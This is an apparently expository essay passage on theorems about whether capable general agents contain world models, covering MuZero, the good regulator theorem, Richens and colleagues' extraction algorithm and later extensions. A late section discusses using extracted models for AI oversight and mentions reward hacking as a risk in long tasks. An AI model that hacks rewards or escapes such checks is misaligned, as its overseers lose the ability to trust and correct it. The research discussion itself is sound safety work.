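Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021, under some simplifications, that reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper bound on its proper value equivalence error, but only for its current policy. To cover more policies, they stored some of MuZero's earlier ones and trained the model to predict their values too. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

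*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model in pole balancing, a simulated lunar landing and the Atari game *Breakout*. It compared the rewards the model predicted over a few steps with the actual rewards. Predictions for MuZero's own policy were very accurate over short periods, but the errors grew over the five or ten steps the model was trained to predict. The model was also less accurate for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In two of the three environments, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agent learned later.

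He and colleagues then removed MuZero's learned preferences among actions, so the search had to rely on the model to find good ones. They also replaced the learned values at the end of each simulated sequence with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the lunar landing and *Breakout*. In pole balancing it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the true model. Restoring the preferences kept the search closer to familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate.

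In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained another network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted boards stayed close to the real ones for several moves and became blurry after about 20. In three Atari games the pictures were less accurate, especially for small moving objects. In *Breakout*, the ball was missing even from pictures of the current state. The network that drew the pictures may have failed to recover the ball, which MuZero can't have discarded as irrelevant because it is essential to the game.

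The search often worked despite these errors. In Gomoku it sometimes continued past the end of the game and produced impossible boards, but its values stayed accurate for about ten further moves. In Go, averaging over many simulated positions cancelled some of the errors. More search helped in both board games, but in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations per move.

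The theory allows an agent trained for one reward to succeed with a model that would be a poor basis for other tasks, and MuZero's behaviour fits this. But the experiments don't show that value equivalence caused the model's errors. A model trained to predict observations might also be inaccurate about actions missing from its data, but He and colleagues did not test one. In the experiments by Guei and colleagues, drawing the pictures was part of the training, so the hidden states were also trained to record what was on the screen. When the 2020 study added a similar objective, MuZero's model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change in any important way.

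### The good regulator theorem

A much older argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that successful control requires a model. They concluded that the brain must learn by modelling its environment.

In their setting, a system is in a random state S, a regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. For example, S might be whether the weather is cold or warm, R whether a heater is on or off, and Z the temperature of the room. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

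The proof covers a regulator that sometimes turns the heater on in cold weather and sometimes leaves it off. If the two responses lead to different temperatures, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that produces the already more common temperature. If they lead to the same temperature, the randomness has no effect on it, and a simpler regulator would always choose the same response.

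Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its response depends on the system's state through a fixed rule, but that rule can be trivial. If a cellar stays at 15 °C in any weather as long as the heater is off, "always off" is an optimal regulator that contains no information about the weather. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a heater that always keeps a room at 40 °C would score as well as one that keeps it at 20 °C. In the proof, the regulator can also respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer that state from incomplete evidence.

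In a discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a commenter objected that a thermostat controls a room's temperature without modelling anything, just by measuring the temperature and correcting any error. Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of control and thought it inferior, because the regulator can respond only after an error occurs. They noted that a cow does better, because its body starts to produce more heat when cold air reaches its skin, before its blood has cooled. The example gives a reason to prefer early information, but it doesn't show that a regulator needs a model to use that information.

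### Remembering before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth first repaired the theorem for a regulator that has only partial evidence about the state, an observation X, and tries to maximise expected utility. The regulator's posterior is the probability of each possible state given X. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same action is best after both, so the simplest optimal regulator acts only on the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to regulators that minimise entropy. It stresses that the result concerns behaviour, so the regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior but may not do so internally.

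Wentworth then changed the order of events. The regulator sees X, stores something in its memory M, and only later learns Y, which determines the "game" it has to play. It chooses its action from M and Y, without access to X. The argument has four premises:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must remember what it needs from the first.
- Memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can without losing performance.
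- The possible games are varied enough. For any two observations that lead to different posteriors, at least one game requires different play.

M must be equivalent to the posterior over the system's state, with a one-to-one match between memories and posteriors. If two observations give different posteriors, some later game requires different actions, so the memories must differ. If the posteriors are the same, storing two different memories would be wasteful because one is enough for both.

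For example, suppose an agent briefly glimpses a distant lamp and judges the chance that it is on to be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. Later, the agent may have to accept or refuse one of two bets. Both win 1 if the lamp was on, but if it was off, one loses 1 and the other loses 3.

| Chance that the lamp was on | Bet that may lose 1 | Bet that may lose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.6 | Accept | Refuse |
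| 0.9 | Accept | Accept |

An agent that will only face the first bet can use the same memory for 0.6 and 0.9, but one that may face either bet needs three different memories. Two tasks are enough to separate all the posteriors here because there are only three. Three arbitrary labels, with a list of the right answers for each, would work as well as storing the probabilities as numbers.

### How much depends on each premise

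Optimality is an idealisation, and small departures from it have small effects. Suppose the agent treats a probability of 0.62 as if it were 0.60. On any bet that wins 1, this can lower its expected reward by at most about 0.05, and only if the right decision changes between the two probabilities. A nearly optimal agent can therefore treat similar posteriors as the same, but it must distinguish very different ones if some game depends on the difference.

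The two stages are more important. If the agent knows its task when it sees the lamp, it can decide immediately and remember only "accept" or "refuse". If it can look again later, it may not need to remember anything. Reward-free exploration fits the premise well because the agent can't collect more data once it has the reward.

If an agent is under no pressure to minimize its memory, the posterior can still be calculated from that memory, but the two may not be equivalent. For example, an agent that stores its complete recordings keeps more than the posterior. Whether generality requires knowledge depends only on whether the posterior can be calculated from the agent's memory. Real neural networks have limited capacity, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they store only the minimum.

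David Blackwell's theorem on the comparison of experiments, proved in the early 1950s, makes this half of the argument more general. An experiment here is any source of evidence about an unknown state. One experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when someone could reproduce the results of the second by adding random noise to those of the first, without knowing the state. So if an agent's memory is as useful as its original observations for every decision about the state, the memory must contain everything the observations revealed about that state, though it need not be as small as possible.

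Blackwell's theorem also shows why the range of tasks matters. In many pairs of experiments, each is more useful than the other for some tasks. For example, an agent that remembers only its room and another that remembers only the lamp will each do better at some tasks, and neither can reproduce the other's information by adding noise to its own. Blackwell's theorem considers every decision problem, but Wentworth's fourth premise needs only enough games to distinguish the posteriors that can actually occur.

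The conclusion is about what the agent knows of the system's state, whereas a world model, in the narrow sense used here, describes transition probabilities. The two coincide only if the unknown state includes how the world works. Suppose the agent has explored the corridor and learned whether the lamp is randomly on half the time or 70% of the time. If its only task is to reach C, it can forget which. If a later task might give a reward of 0.6 per step in C and 1 per step in B while the lamp is on, it needs to remember. B gives 0.5 per step on average if the lamp is on half the time, so the agent should go to C, but 0.7 if the lamp is on 70% of the time, so the agent should stay in B. The more values the reward in C might take, the more precisely the agent has to remember how often the lamp is on.

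In this setting, a transition probability matters to both arguments if changing it would change an update or a decision for some task in the family. Value equivalence assumes that the agent plans with a model. The memory argument doesn't, but it allows the knowledge to take any form, including a long list of policies for different rewards.

### Models that an observer attributes to an agent

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that every good regulator has a model in a much weaker sense. Their agent has an internal state, acts on an environment and receives sensor readings, all without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of internal and environmental states. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one starting point from which the combined state stays in the good set forever.

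The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent by picking a group of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. In each internal state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the group. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings. They change like the beliefs of a person who knows how the environment works, rules out impossible states and is free to forget some details.

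This theorem doesn't assume that the agent decides optimally or that using memory carries a penalty, but the model it provides may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can therefore attribute only a single unchanging belief to it, that the door is in one of the acceptable states. Similarly, an observer can say that a corridor agent that starts in C and always goes right always believes it is in C. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change in detail as clues rule out suspects.

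The model also depends on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success and which group of combinations to use. Different choices can lead the observer to attribute different beliefs to the same physical system. Virgo and colleagues accept this but add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

Their theorem applies to one good set at a time, so it doesn't require the agent's internal state to record anything about its surroundings. The agent does need such a record if it may later face a variety of tasks. For example, a device with only one internal state would have to answer each lamp bet the same way whatever it had seen, so it couldn't choose correctly in both bets after all three glimpses.

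## What the behaviour of a many-goal agent reveals about its world

Someone who saw which of the two lamp bets the agent accepted could tell whether it put the chance that the lamp was on at 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to transition probabilities. It proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can estimate its environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Unlike value equivalence, the theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans with a model, and unlike the good regulator theorem, it doesn't count a constant response as a model.

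Richens and colleagues conclude that any model-free agent that handles many tasks and environments must have learned a model of the world implicitly if it is reliable at long tasks. The success of such agents therefore supports the roboticist Rodney Brooks less than it seems to. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could act intelligently by responding to what it senses, without any internal representation.

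### Goals with several steps

The theorem concerns a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state, never chooses at random, and can get from every state to every other. The theorem doesn't apply to the original three-room corridor, where the agent can't go back to the left, but it does apply to the slippery corridor, where every action can lead to every room.

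A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable state-action pairs and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and a larger goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that all have to succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chances of completing the repair with its chances of finding an engineer.

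The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, between 0 and 1, and a maximum depth n, and for every goal up to that depth it must satisfy

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.2, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training, and whether or not its preferences are rational.

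### Reading a probability from a series of choices

Suppose that "right" now takes the agent from B to C with probability 0.3 in the slippery corridor, and that an observer wants to find this number. The agent starts in A. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- take "right" as the first action, then go right from B ten times and land in C at most k times;
- take "stay" as the first action, then go right from B ten times and land in C more than k times.

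The agent has no time limit for returning to B between trials, and it will always get there eventually. It cannot change the odds of landing in C from B, so the number of landings in C has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that comes up heads 30% of the time. The agent's only real decision is its first action, which commits it to one of the alternatives.

| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k landings | Best first action |
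|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Stay |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Stay |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Stay |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Right |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

An optimal agent switches to "right" at k = 3. It would do so only if the probability of reaching C were between about 0.26 and 0.36, and dividing 3 by the 10 trials gives an estimate of 0.3. (The published pseudocode subtracts a half from k first, which gives 0.25, but the difference shrinks as the number of trials grows.) Each of these goals has a depth of 21, counting the first action and two simple goals per trial: go right from B, then land in C or somewhere else.

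The observer needs only the agent's first actions. The agent must choose these before it has tried anything, so it can't consult the world instead of a model of it.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete transition table. The same algorithm works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. The theorem assumes agents that are competent at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small number of either-or goals like these.

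The switching point is less precise for an imperfect agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4. It can't switch at k = 1, because it would then succeed 15% of the time when 85% was possible.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

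|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table gives the largest possible error for a transition with probability 0.3.

| Trials | Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

By this bound, an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 2,001 reveals as much as an optimal agent at depth 201. For near-optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

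Rare transitions are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent might behave as if the transition never happened. Richens and colleagues infer that agents with limited horizons or moderate failure rates need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions.

### One-step goals reveal no probabilities

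The results are very different for a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose its goal is to be in C at the next step, and it chooses "right" in B. The observer learns that "right" is at least as likely as "stay" to lead to C, but not how likely either action is. The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.002 and 0.001.

Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot bound any single transition probability from an agent's choices on one-step goals, even if the agent chooses optimally for every such goal. Their proof considers worlds in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value between 0 and 1.

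With 20 states, a one-step goal could name any of more than a million sets of states, but an agent could pursue all of these goals without revealing a single probability, because each goal only compares one action with another. The ten-trial goals are more informative because both alternatives depend on the same transition, so varying k compares that transition's probability with a series of fixed thresholds.

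### A test in a small random world

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

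| Steps of training | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 100 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The errors still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its conditions. A low average failure rate therefore seems to be enough in practice, at least in a world this small. Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly reduced the errors, presumably because those that remained came from the agents' own mistakes about the world.

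The paper defines the average error over all combinations of state, action and next state. If that includes impossible combinations, guessing zero every time would give an average error of 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each action add up to 1. Only the better-trained agents yield a lower error.

The agents were also model-based. Each one estimated a transition table from its experience and planned with it, though the extraction algorithm never saw the table. The experiment shows that the extraction works when an agent has a model, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without one develops one.

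### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can avoid learning about its world by choosing at random only if its failure rate is at least 0.5. Such an agent can toss a fair coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. An agent with a lower failure rate has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference in likelihood is large enough, and the observer looks for the point where its preference changes.

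With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must favour any alternative whose chance of success is above 0.625. In the ten-trial example, it must favour "more than k" at k = 0 and 1, and "at most k" from k = 3 onwards. At k = 2 it may favour either, because the more likely alternative has a 0.62 chance of success, just below the threshold. The error still falls as goals get longer, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that never randomise.

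Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and even to worlds where every state looks the same. This works because the ten-trial goals require no skill. An agent that wanders at random will eventually go right from B ten times, and its chance of landing in C at most three times is the same as any other agent's. It only has to know which alternative is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

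This extension relies on the goals having no deadline and being defined by the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If goals depend only on what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Which transitions an observer can recover in less extreme cases is an open question.

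Another improvement is to use simpler goals. "At most three landings in ten" covers every permitted order of successes and failures, and the two halves of the goal together contain 1,024 sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "start with 'right' and then land in C once, or start with 'stay' and then miss C m times in a row". The chance of one landing is 0.3, while the chance of m misses in a row is 0.7 for one, 0.49 for two, 0.34 for three and 0.24 for four. An optimal agent therefore starts with "stay" up to m = 3 and with "right" from m = 4, which puts the probability of a landing between 0.28 and 0.32.

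The simplified algorithm in the 20-state experiment uses goals of this kind. Cifuentes proves that the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n for optimal agents and for those with failure rates below 0.5. This is faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues, but slightly slower than the 1/n rate their proof gives for optimal agents.

### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem requires one failure rate to hold for every goal in the set, which is hard to achieve when goals are long. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a memoryless agent, which chooses its action from the current state and the goal alone, cannot keep to any failure rate below 1 at every depth unless it is optimal. Suppose an agent succeeds at some goal 99% as often as the best possible agent. The observer can ask it to achieve this goal 69 times, returning to the start each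 time. Its relative success rate is then at most 0.99⁶⁹, which is just under a half, and approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows.

This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns a fixed depth, but it limits their conclusion that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if its goals are long enough. An imperfect memoryless agent eventually can't maintain a fixed failure rate as its goals get longer, so the observer can't keep lengthening the goals to get a more accurate model.

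Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent one transition at a time. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r landings and exactly r + 1. With ten trials and a probability of 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three landings to two and also prefers three to four, which places the probability between 3/11 and 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, about 0.32. For m trials and a failure rate below 0.5 on these goals, the error is at most

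1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks quickly as trials are added, but the second doesn't shrink. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this bound is tighter than the one from Richens and colleagues up to about 290 trials and looser after that.

The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It works out which range of probabilities would fit the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true value lies inside that range. Lu and colleagues point out that only this check uses the true value, while the estimate comes from the agent's choices. They suggest that a simulator or recorded data could supply the true value. But the procedure is better understood as an audit of the agent, because an observer who already has that value isn't discovering anything about the world.

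In a random world with 20 states, the audit certified only about 7% of the tested transitions at δ = 0.01 and 29% at δ = 0.1, using 100 trials. In a maze with 625 cells, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the audit, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents, like those of Richens and colleagues, planned with models they had estimated from experience.

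Another of their theorems shows why an outside check is needed. Whenever an agent does badly at a set of goals, the same behaviour would count as good under some false model of the world. Suppose the agent wrongly treats the chance of getting from B to C as 0.6. It will switch at k = 6, and an observer who assumes it is competent will conclude that the chance is 0.6. But at k = 5 the agent has picked an alternative that succeeds 5% of the time over one that succeeds 95% of the time. The observer can discover this only by watching the trials or by knowing the true probability.

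### When the agent doesn't know which world it is in

So far the agent has had one environment to learn. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that may be in any of several environments, or domains, and aren't told which. The domain stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent has to infer it from what happens.

Their main theorem concerns a state that the agent must pass through in two domains, where the same goal requires different actions in each. If the agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory on reaching that state must differ between them, because otherwise it would behave the same way in both and do badly in at least one. The closer the agent is to optimal and the more a wrong action hurts performance, the more its memories must differ. Two domains that require the same actions can share a memory, however different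 their transition probabilities are. The memory argument in the previous section gave a similar result for an agent that learns its task late, whereas here the agent knows its goal from the start and the domain is hidden.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether it must reach the upper or the lower end, but in one of the two domains the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of trials, worse than the 50% it would have achieved by always committing to one arm, because conflicting training in the two domains kept it from settling on a choice. An agent that could see its last three states and actions succeeded in 88% of trials. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded in 75% to 78%.

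The researchers then tried to identify the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit this was impossible for every agent, since nothing in the corridor shows whether the actions are swapped. After an agent had tried one arm and come back, they could identify the domain with at least 97% accuracy if the agent had memory, but only at chance level if it didn't. No agent in ForkWorld can be near-optimal in the sense the theorem requires, because that would require its memory to differ between domains when it first reaches the fork. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem's idea but doesn't test its bound.

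Telling two domains apart requires much less than knowing their transition probabilities. In ForkWorld, a single bit is enough. To show that the agent has a model, Yamin and colleagues also assume that its memory can predict the values of a rich set of extra goals, each of which tests what happens at the next step. They prove that someone could then decode the local transition probabilities from the memory. This result follows mostly from the added assumption. If one of the extra goals gives a reward of 1 for landing in C and 0 otherwise, the value of an action under that goal is the probability that the action leads to C.

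### New goals and new environments

Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes what influences what. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition. If an agent can keep achieving its aim while parts of the world are disturbed, it must know what directly affects that aim, what affects those things, and so on back through the chain of causes.

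A transition table can leave out what causes what. Suppose that whenever the corridor's lamp is on, a patch of light appears on the wall in the same step. The table records that the two always occur together, and it would be the same if the patch lit the lamp. An agent that plans with the table can serve every goal in this corridor optimally, including goals about the lamp or the patch, without knowing which causes which. Now suppose someone hangs a cloth between the lamp and the wall. An agent that knows the lamp causes the patch can predict that the patch will vanish and the lamp will stay on, but an agent can't predict this from the table alone.

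Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The table contains some causal information, since it records how each action affects the next state, but Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs if only its goals vary.

### What the theorem implies about an agent's mind

"Contain" in the paper's title, and "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest more than the theorem establishes. One problem is that the proof uses artificial goals. Few people would ask a robot to go right from room B ten times and land in room C no more than three times. An agent could navigate very well and still handle such requests badly, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it. A forward-backward agent in its usual form couldn't accept this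 goal as a prompt either, because success depends on a running count and not on a sum of rewards for individual states.

Richens and colleagues reply that recent agents can already follow new instructions written in the logic the paper uses for goals. They also expect many other sets of simple tasks to support the same conclusion, and propose looking for them. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for an agent to know its world, but until someone finds such a set made up of ordinary tasks, it doesn't show that every agent that can do many tasks meets that condition.

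The observer also supplies the categories. The goals mention rooms A, B and C, so the extracted table has a row for each room whether or not the agent divides the corridor that way. The method fills in the numbers but can't reveal which concepts the agent uses. Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks have a related problem, since they often choose in advance which features to look for. Richens and colleagues see an advantage in their own algorithm, which needs no trained decoder and no access to the network's internals. Researchers who look inside networks usually have to train a separate decoder for each one, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the decoder.

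A more basic objection is that a policy can determine a probability without the agent storing it. An agent could have a list with "stay" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "right" for every higher k. Anyone who knows the agent is competent can deduce from this list that the probability is between 0.26 and 0.36, but the agent may never have made that deduction or used the number to plan. Richens and colleagues accept this. They claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They add that a network's activations produce its policy, so the information must be somewhere in those activations.

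The theorem concerns the content of the agent's knowledge and leaves its encoding open. There is some reason to expect a compact encoding. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real network could store a separate answer for each. Storing the probabilities and calculating the answers would take far less memory. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the theorem doesn't exclude other shortcuts.

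The extracted model may also differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with older results in decision theory, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires. An observer may be able to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so the beliefs don't show that the agent has learned anything. The new theorem is about the true probabilities, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. If the agent instead acts consistently with its own model, even a wrong one, the same algorithm recovers that model. The agent that switches at k = 6 would reveal its mistaken belief of 0.6. The algorithm can also miss knowledge that the agent doesn't act on, for instance because it plans badly. A decoder trained on the agent's activations might find that knowledge.

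### Extracted models and oversight

Richens and colleagues think that extracted models could help people supervise advanced AI. Several safety proposals depend on an accurate model of the environment, for example to check whether a plan is safe before the agent carries it out. The worry is that model-free agents will become capable in environments that people can't model, so nobody can judge their plans. By the theorem, people could extract the missing model from a sufficiently capable agent's choices. This model would also become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) to matter most.

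The theorem also implies that if no person or agent can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can guarantee good results on long tasks there. It would have to keep learning as it acted, only as fast as the world provided new experience.

The existing algorithms are far from practical for oversight. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, but one with a million states and ten actions has ten trillion. Richens and colleagues call for methods that scale better and work in more general environments. The supervisor would also need a list of states to ask about, which is hard to write for an environment that people don't understand.

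Lu and colleagues propose a more modest use. A supervisor could test an agent in a trusted simulator, certify the transitions it handles well and restrict it to plans that rely on those. They make no claim about other transitions, because poor behaviour there might come from a wrong model or from bad planning. This approach needs a reliable source of true probabilities. Richens and colleagues most want to address the case where the agent knows its environment better than the supervisor does. In that case, the supervisor has no such source and can't easily tell superior knowledge from a consistent mistake.

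## Whether generality makes abstractions less alien

A transition table extracted from an agent's choices uses the observer's list of states, so it doesn't show whether the agent itself divides up the world as people do. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a common hope about this. If reality has natural divisions that every capable learner must eventually discover, people could read an AI's concepts off a shared map instead of translating between unrelated schemes. For agents built to serve many tasks, the argument has five steps:

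1. An agent with one reward can group states in ways that people find odd.
2. Each added task rules out some of these groupings.
3. The groupings that survive many tasks reflect the structure of the world itself.
4. People's concepts track the same structure.
5. More general agents are therefore easier for people to understand.

This conclusion is easily confused with two weaker ones, that general agents omit less about their world and that they agree more with one another. Those could both be true without people understanding any of the agents better. For instance, two agents could store the same complete model in the same unreadable form.

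### Counting the groupings that a task allows

The corridor with the fair-coin lamp has six states, which can be sorted into groups in 203 ways. Only a few of these groupings pass bisimulation, the strict test for safe merging.

| Rewards the agent must serve | Groupings that pass the test |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 19 |
| 1 in C | 8 |
| Every reward that depends on the room alone | 8 |
| The same, plus 1 in B while the lamp is on | 4 |
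| Every reward on the six states | 1 |

Some of the 19 groupings in the top row are very odd. One puts A and C with the lamp on in the same group as B with the lamp off, and puts the other three states in a second group. It would be hard to find a word for either group.

But the single task "reach C" rules out every grouping that mixes rooms, because each room is a different number of steps from the reward. The eight remaining groupings differ only in which rooms have separate states for the two lamp settings. One ordinary reward can therefore produce familiar categories. Adding all the other rewards on the rooms rules out nothing more, because "reach C" already separates every room.

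The count also covers only what an agent is allowed to merge. A trained network can keep the lamp's setting because nothing in its training removes it, so agents with one reward may be less odd than the theory permits.

### The multitask scaling hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh et al. (2024) give a general version of the idea that tasks narrow the range of possible representations. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are competent for N tasks than for any smaller number, so models that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions. They use it to help explain their larger claim that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best solution, and a bias towards simple solutions to lead different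 networks to the same one.

Huh and colleagues measure agreement between two models by finding each data item's nearest neighbours in both and counting how many the models share. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models when captions were compared with their matching images. However, the scores for language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because the models differed in architecture, training objective and data.

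Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that perform well at many tasks. A system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They add that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of data.

A stronger objection is that tasks constrain what information an agent represents more than how the agent encodes it. The agent that numbered the six corridor states arbitrarily could have used any of 720 orders, and no task rules out any of them as long as the rest of the network can translate the numbers into actions. If generality also makes encodings more alike, the cause must be something other than the information the tasks require, such as how the network computes its answers.

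### A case where tasks also constrain the encoding

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that many tasks can constrain both. In their setting, a system receives noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates. The observations may be a complicated transformation of the point, as a camera image is of an object's position. For every task, the system must give the correct probability that the point is on a particular side of that task's straight boundary.

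Suppose there are two coordinates, and the system has seen enough to locate the point with a standard error of 0.1. If it gives an 84% chance that the point is to the right of a vertical line, its best estimate must be about one standard error, or 0.1, to the right of that line. If it gives a 98% chance that the point is above a horizontal line, the estimate must be about 0.2 above it. Anyone who knows these boundaries can therefore calculate the estimate from the two probabilities. With D coordinates, D tasks are enough if their boundaries face in D independent directions. The calculation requires noise, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show which side of a boundary the point is on, but not how far away it is.

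The information must therefore be present. Vafidis and colleagues then show that if the system computes its answers by applying an S-shaped function to its internal state, as many networks do, a weighted sum of the state's entries approximately recovers each coordinate. With random boundaries and far more tasks than coordinates, the coordinates also lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so reading one hardly interferes with reading another. Recurrent networks and GPT-2 transformers trained on such tasks developed representations of this kind. The system doesn't have to be perfect. If its errors are independent and average out to zero, the error in the recovered point halves each time the number of tasks quadruples.

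The theorem is the strongest support for the argument, but it assumes favourable conditions. The tasks are defined by straight boundaries in the space of hidden coordinates, so the designer has already expressed them in the terms that the system then learns. The system also reports exact probabilities, which reveal more than actions such as accepting or refusing a bet on the lamp. The result about weighted sums concerns only the state from which the network computes its answers, and other layers could hold the same information in a form that is harder to read out.

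### Seven tasks on one map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Core Francisco Park, 2026) tests the multitask scaling hypothesis in a world whose true layout is known, the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city has a random number as its name. Small transformers, which are never shown the coordinates, learn to complete statements such as "the distance between city 865 and city 4879 is 769", written in a compact code.

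The seven geometric tasks are to find the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle or the area formed by three cities, the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners, whether a city lies inside a group of others, and whether two lines between cities cross.

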